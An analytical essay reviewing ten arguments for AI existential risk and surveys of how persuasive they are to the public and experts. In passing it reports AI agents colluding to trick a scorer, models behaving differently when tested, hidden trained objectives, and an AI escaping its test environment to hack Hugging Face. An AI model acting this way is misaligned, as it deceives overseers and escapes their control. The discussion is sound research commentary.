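They describe two kinds of trap. The first is selection pressure, where whatever survives best spreads, whether or not anyone likes it. In an example from AI Impacts, a company that uses a safer but more expensive pesticide might lose business to a seller that uses the cheap one. AI could find more effective pesticides whose harms are harder to trace, and competition might then force every company to use them.

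The second argument is about a risky race. Suppose two countries would both prefer to develop a weapon slowly and safely. If each thinks the other may rush, each may rush too, because coming second looks worse than taking the risk. Both can mean well and still end up in a race neither wanted. AI developers face a similar problem, because a company that slows down to work on safety bears the disadvantage of the delay alone, while everyone shares the benefit.

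Hammond and colleagues give a fuller taxonomy of the risks from interactions between AI agents in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). The three types of failure are miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals fail to work together; conflict, where their goals clash; and collusion, where they cooperate in ways people don't want. Selection pressure is one of seven risk factors for these failures. Grace and Young's argument covers conflict best. It leaves out collusion, which the OpenAI agents showed to be a practical problem when they worked together to trick a scorer.

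AI could also make competition less destructive. AI Impacts points out that racing depends on some uncertainty about who will win, so better information about each side's position might reduce racing. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of AI that spots trucks in satellite images, which makes violations of nuclear treaties easier to detect. Countries might even let an AI inspector into each other's weapons laboratories. If both sides could examine its design, they could check that it would report only violations, which would remove the risk of leaking military secrets.

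This is a promising idea, but inspecting the code around a model wouldn't be enough. Both countries would also have to trust the model itself, and researchers have shown that developers can train models to pursue simple hidden objectives. Whether anyone could find such an objective in the inspector depends on how well people understand the insides of AI systems.

Even if AI intensifies competition overall, the argument doesn't show how that leads to existential risk. AI Impacts admits that it knows of no case where the outcome is that bad. The missing premise would have to be something like "competition will become so intense that people can't stop it before they lose nearly everything", which is far more controversial than either premise in the post.

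### Powerful black boxes

Engineers usually build a machine by working out what each part should do. AI developers instead start with a random system and repeatedly adjust it towards the behaviour they want. They end up with a working system but don't know what mechanisms it uses. The argument is that poorly understood systems are more likely to have undesired consequences, which may be catastrophic if the systems are powerful.

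In *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, Grace, Young and Hart (2024) object that this is not so unusual. Drug development also seems to involve a lot of trial and error with little understanding of mechanisms, and medicine has done more good than harm. But medical researchers manage this ignorance by being cautious. They test a new drug on a few volunteers before giving it to millions of patients, and would expect frequent accidental deaths if they didn't.

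Developers also test AI systems before release, but these tests are less reliable than clinical trials of drugs. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which a drug can't do. A model may therefore behave well in testing and badly after release.

*Ten counter-arguments* gives a different objection, which is that people can build an engine with a good high-level understanding of the gas, without knowing how each atom behaves. This works for gases because the movements of individual atoms average out predictably. It is unclear whether anything similar holds for AI systems. Bengio and colleagues write that even developers often can't meaningfully explain a model's behaviour, anticipate specific failures or show that those failures won't happen.

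Interpretability research, which studies the mechanisms inside AI models, has made the models less opaque. But two leading teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems by December 2025. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic.

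Researchers can now use a model's internal activity to investigate why it misbehaved and to look for problems that don't appear in its written reasoning. But they can't fully explain how a leading model works or prove that it has no dangerous tendencies. The work is becoming more urgent because newer models, Lindsey notes, can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

The premise about understanding is still largely true two years after the post, but it isn't enough to show that AI could cause human extinction. Grace and colleagues concede that the argument gives a reason to expect unusually high risks but doesn't indicate their scale. A poorly understood spam filter, for example, will make mistakes without killing anyone. To get from mistakes to extinction, the argument needs another reason from the list, such as agents that seek power or people who hand over their decisions.

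### Large impacts

The argument from large impacts is that AI will have very large effects on human society, and that large effects generally raise the chance of large risks.

The first premise is plausible but hard to make precise. Grace and Young object that "AI" covers many technologies, and almost any group of technologies that large has large effects. The world would be very different if it stopped producing electricity, but nobody concludes that electricity companies are an existential risk. They also argue that if tiny actions often have enormous consequences, as in the butterfly effect, the same reasoning would imply that people should never leave the house.

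The second premise is probably true, but it is almost useless without numbers. Suppose an ordinary technology has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity, and a technology with very large effects is a hundred times as dangerous. Large effects have then "raised the risk" to only one in ten million, which is still very little to worry about.

AI Impacts is fairly open about these limits. It suggests that thinking about the size of an impact helps rule out trivial questions, such as which jam to buy, but is much less useful for comparing big ones, such as whether to work on AI or on improving institutions. The argument is a decent reason to look into AI's risks, but assessing them requires other arguments.

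### Is AI just a multiplier?

*Ten counter-arguments* extends the complaint about electricity to several of the arguments, saying they take something bad that people might do, multiply it by AI, and get an existential risk. The author makes this charge most directly against catastrophic tools, multi-agent dynamics and large impacts. The paper also says that the black-box argument multiplies small problems in small models until they become terrible, and that human non-alignment is a problem with any sufficiently powerful technology. The author thinks that if this reasoning works against AI, it also works against technological progress in general, which the author says has mostly been good.

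The charge succeeds against the large impacts argument, whose only premise about AI is that it is important. It also mostly succeeds against the multi-agent dynamics argument, because trade, railways and the telegraph intensified competition too. To answer it, a proponent would need to explain how competition between AI systems, or between people who have them, is different.

This objection is much less convincing against the argument about catastrophic tools. The author argues that if humanity can't handle a new kind of nuclear weapon invented with AI, it probably couldn't handle one invented by humans either. But it matters when the weapon arrives and who can build it. Countries have had decades to develop treaties and safeguards for nuclear weapons, and small groups still find them very hard to make. The version about unpopular projects is also specific to AI, because electricity made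 workers more productive but a would-be mass murderer still had to recruit them.

The charge also misses the distinctive part of the black-box argument, which is that AI, unlike most powerful machines, comes from a process that leaves its makers unable to explain how it works. The human non-alignment argument is harder to defend, since AI Impacts accepts that the underlying problem isn't specific to AI. Only the claim that AI will bring the problem on unusually quickly is specific to AI.

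Even where the charge succeeds, it shows only that an argument is too general. A technology that doubled everyone's power and one that multiplied it by a million would both be "multipliers", but it would be reasonable to fear the second much more. The multiplier also applies to good things, including medicine, defence and safety research. These arguments therefore need an estimate of how large AI's effect will be, and a reason to think it will help destruction more than protection. Only the catastrophic tools argument contains a serious attempt to give that reason.

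### Expert opinion

The last argument relies on expert opinion instead of the reasoning above. Its premises are that AI researchers, skilled forecasters and a few other groups are best placed to judge the risk, and that the median members of these groups often give substantial probabilities, "e.g. 0.4% to 5%", to human extinction or similar disempowerment.

Grace and Young don't give a source for the range, but its ends match two well-known sets of estimates. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The 5% matches AI Impacts' own 2023 survey of AI researchers.

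The range is a little misleading at both ends. The tournament question counted only outcomes that left fewer than 5,000 people alive, so the 0.38% excludes futures where humans survive without any influence. At the high end, the post leaves out a median of 10%. The survey had three versions of its question about extinction or similar disempowerment, with medians of 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

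Newer figures are higher, but they are for much less severe outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. The experts considered one scenario where companies and governments add no further AI-specific protections, and another where they take practical, cost-effective measures. The table shows the experts' average probability of a catastrophe from four of the risks.

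| Risk | No further protections | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that asked about the chance of 800 million deaths, where estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. They also warn that small changes to the definitions could shift the results. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with practical measures, which may partly reflect how people fill in a scale with "catastrophic" at one end.

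#### Do these numbers count as evidence?

One LessWrong reader thought this argument looked "obviously good" and was surprised that others found it the least compelling. People who replied raised three main problems with it.

One objection was that AI experts have a poor record. A commenter wrote that these experts had mostly dismissed the idea of human-level AI, and that five years earlier one could have made a good case for a near-consensus against AI risk. Another added that expertise in building AI systems is not expertise in predicting their effects on civilisation. Grace and Young make a similar counterargument. They say that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and they know of none that has shown it for speculative events more than five years away.

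The same critic of the experts' record also said that slight changes to the wording of questions in AI Impacts' surveys had made a 20-year difference to predictions of when advanced AI would arrive. The extinction questions have a similar flaw. The median was 10% in the version that asked only about catastrophes caused by humans' inability to control AI, but 5% in one that asked about catastrophes from AI in general, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

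The third complaint was that expert opinion doesn't explain how AI would be dangerous. Experts' beliefs don't make AI dangerous, and knowing them wouldn't help an alignment researcher decide what mathematics to do.

That last complaint is right about what the argument is useful for, but expert opinion is still evidence. A patient can learn a lot from a doctor's diagnosis without understanding the disease. The reader who started the discussion made the related point that experts could have agreed that AI was safe, and they didn't. Their concern is especially informative to people outside their social circle.

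The complaints about track records and wording are better reasons to distrust the exact numbers than to replace them with zero, since a poor forecaster can guess too low as well as too high. Even the superforecasters, who have the best records, disagreed with each other by orders of magnitude.

How much the argument should persuade someone depends on what they already know. *Ten counter-arguments*, whose author is one of the experts in question, recommends it to laypeople but not to people who can form their own informed opinion. Many experts are worried because of agents, weapons or loss of control, so a reader who has already taken those arguments into account should update less on the experts' conclusion, to avoid counting the same arguments twice.

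## Which arguments did readers and the public find convincing?

Grace and Young put a poll under each argument on the AI Impacts blog, asking "do you find this argument compelling?" Readers were also polled on all ten arguments in a LessWrong comment, with the same question. They could choose from four answers. The argument from expert opinion ranked last on LessWrong. The voters had chosen to read a long post about AI risk, and many had probably seen the arguments before, so their votes are weak evidence of what persuades newcomers.

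People also interpreted the question differently. The blog reader who could not tell whether the polls were about "possible" or "likely" answered as if they were about "likely", and often voted no. This reader mostly hears people argue over whether the risk is below 20% or above 50%. A risk below 20% would make AI a threat worth working hard on, while a near certainty would call for drastic measures. Two people who both think the risk is 10% could therefore vote in opposite ways. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside an AI lab may use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a drug.

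Some LessWrong readers wanted to answer in numbers. One found all ten arguments concerning, but to very different degrees. Another suggested asking how high each argument would raise a reader's probability of catastrophe, with options from 0.01% to 90%. The objection was that the answer would depend on the reader's starting probability. An argument that doubles the odds would raise a probability of 50% to 67%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.5%. The reader who suggested the question replied that people should imagine they had seen none of the other arguments, which would be hard for someone who had just read all ten.

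Another complaint was that LessWrong is the wrong place to test a message meant for other people, though Grace and Young had also tested the arguments on the public.

### The survey of 570 Americans

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, published on 4 September 2024, Grace and Young describe a "small and scrappy poll" of about 570 Americans. They recruited participants through Positly, an online platform for finding study participants, and ran the poll in four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. They were curious whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to convince the public.

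Each participant went through four steps:

1. They gave their p(doom), the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered.
2. They read one of eleven texts. Ten were the arguments in the post, and the eleventh was a "control argument", which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.
3. They said whether they understood the text and what they thought of it, and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5.
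4. They gave their p(doom) again.

The starting figures were high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

The first results confused Grace and Young because people tended to lower their p(doom) after reading an argument for AI risk, even though they often called it fairly compelling. The early texts had counterarguments underneath, and of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised their p(doom), 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The ten real arguments raised p(doom) by about 1.3% on average, presumably meaning percentage points. For someone who starts at 24%, that increase corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 1.07.

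AI Impacts did not check how easily chance could produce these splits. If everyone who changed their answer were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen about 1% of the time. In the main round, about 100 people went up and 75 went down, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time. The fall is therefore fairly convincing despite the tiny sample, but the rise could easily be due to chance.

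The gap between the two is stronger evidence than the rise alone. If counterarguments made no difference, a gap this large would occur well under 1% of the time. However, Grace and Young compared separate rounds instead of randomly choosing who saw counterarguments, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

One blog commenter found it "embarrassing (as a human)" that counterarguments could reverse the effect, and suggested following each counterargument with a reply. But lowering p(doom) after reading an argument for risk can be reasonable. Someone may start at 24% because they assume that worried experts have excellent reasons. If they find that the reasons are three short premises with two objections underneath, they have learned that the case is weaker than they thought.

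#### How much of this is noise?

The way people entered their answers made a big difference. They could type a number, move a slider or press a button for a range such as 5–25%. People using sliders changed their answers much more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People using buttons gave much lower starting figures, which Young attributes to the "<1%" and "1–5%" buttons making low answers seem more acceptable. Because the input method can change p(doom) substantially, a rise of 1.3 points is weak evidence of persuasion.

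Some answers were also hard to interpret. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness but cut their p(doom) from 26% to 0%. A LessWrong reader with a background in the psychology of argument was not surprised, because people struggle with much easier probabilities. Some people who are told that a group is 70% engineers and 30% lawyers will say that a person picked from it at random is equally likely to be either. Another reader did not know what "substantially disempowered" meant, and could think of versions that didn't sound especially bad.

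The control argument was meant to show the effect of a text with no real argument. It ranked third from bottom at raising p(doom) but third from top for compellingness. AI Impacts calls this "a bit of a blow" to the idea that the public can tell arguments from random noise.

A LessWrong reader's simpler explanation was that the text is a pretty good argument that AI will contribute to music. Participants saw it under a heading that called it an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but they then rated only how compelling they found it. Someone could honestly give it a 4 without thinking that AI-generated songs threaten humanity. This is a good reason to distrust the compellingness ratings, which all averaged between 2 and 3 anyway.

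The changes in p(doom) look more sensible, since eight of the ten real arguments ranked above the music text. But even if all eleven texts were equally ineffective, the music text would rank in the bottom three 27% of the time by chance.

#### The ranking

By their effect on p(doom), the texts fell into four groups, from best to worst:

- **Human processes getting out of hand:** human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and loss of control via speed.
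- **Bad new agents:** the second species argument, competent non-aligned agents and loss of control via inferiority.
- **The texts that Grace and Young thought were worst:** powerful black boxes, large impacts, multi-agent dynamics and the control argument.
- **Last place:** expert opinion.

If the eleven texts were shown equally often in the main round, each had about 45 readers. For an average text, about nine of those readers would raise their p(doom), but chance could easily make that four or fourteen. To reliably distinguish a text that raises p(doom) for 30% of readers from one that raises it for 20%, a survey would need about 290 readers per text, or roughly 3,200 people in total. The order of the texts within each group therefore means very little. The gap between the first two groups is only slightly more reliable, because each group had about 136 readers.

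The argument from expert opinion may well have come last in the survey because participants found it persuasive. According to a commenter on the AI Impacts blog, the survey's version gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on extinction. At least half of the participants had started at 11% or more, so those who trusted the experts had a reason to lower their figure. This can't explain the LessWrong vote, which asked how compelling the arguments were, not how they changed readers' probabilities. One reader proposed a better test, which would present the views of named experts who give more extreme numbers.

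### Do longer arguments work better?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, ran a similar test on AI experts. The survey went to 1,090 people and 111 took part, most of them academic researchers. Each read one of four passages, chosen at random:

- an explanation of alignment fears by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher;
- Bill Joy's warning about the dangers of technology, which is mostly about technologies other than AI;
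- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner;
- a WIRED article about AI that mentions no existential risk, as a baseline.

The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance, and Field found no significant difference between the passages. They liked Russell's passage best. Field thinks the experts' views are hard to change because they are part of settled worldviews. But only 87 people continued past the passages, or about 22 per passage, so the survey could have missed a fairly large effect.

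The experts disagreed about the first premise of the agents argument. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others as an agent that people may be unable to control. About 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, while 51% agreed that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Many experts also didn't know the argument's vocabulary. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those less familiar with such ideas tended to be less worried, though people who are already worried are also more likely to read about these ideas.

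Attending an event on the subject seems to shift people's views more than reading a short passage. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after an hour-long event at Harvard. Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk and then answered counterarguments from Kestin and questions from the audience. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their probability of extinction or severe disempowerment and 6 lowered it. The average rose by about 6 points, from a very high 50.5%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

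This fits the blog commenter's idea that counterarguments weaken an argument less when someone answers them. But it is weak evidence, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. Some people may also have felt they ought to report more concern after hearing him.

Arguments appear much more persuasive when people are asked directly whether they have changed their minds. In a pilot experiment by Noah Wilson, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic AI risks after about three minutes of reading. In Grace and Young's main round, only 20% raised their p(doom). The materials were different, but asking people whether they are more concerned also encourages them to say yes, whereas participants who estimate p(doom) twice have to give a different number the second time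 to show a change.

### Which messages move the public?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to learn which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each participant completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four random messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk came last of the six themes.

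This method always ranks some message last, even if people find every message convincing. A person may also believe that AI could end humanity and still be more willing to sign a petition about their children. The result counts against leading a campaign with extinction, but it is weak evidence of whether people accept the arguments.

A real incident may help convince people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 that reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second described how OpenAI's AI escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many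 were horrified, and warnings of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time and did not randomly assign people to the two versions, so the story may not explain all of the difference in results. Still, the texts in the 2024 survey included no such example. A LessWrong reader complained at the time that the arguments lacked concrete cases of AI behaving badly, which could make them seem incomplete.

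Later polls also give some support to the top of the 2024 ranking, where arguments about people did better than arguments about AI agents. In October 2025, Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* asked 403 people, also recruited through Positly, about 16 concerns. The top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, which all involve people using AI against other people. Superintelligence ranked lower. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. These polls measure worry, though, and people may worry more about scams because scams are common.

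Worry about extinction has also become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, the share barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

The difference between "possible" and "likely" matters in these polls too. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports on a September poll about what AI *could* do. But The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters, polled around the start of June, said extinction from AI was *likely*. Some of the gap may be a real change in opinion over the summer, when the Hugging Face incident became public, but the wording probably explains much of it.

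Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name it. The commenter who explained the expert opinion result had already suspected in 2024 that people state a higher p(doom) than they really believe. The commenter wrote that the world would look quite different if the median person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.
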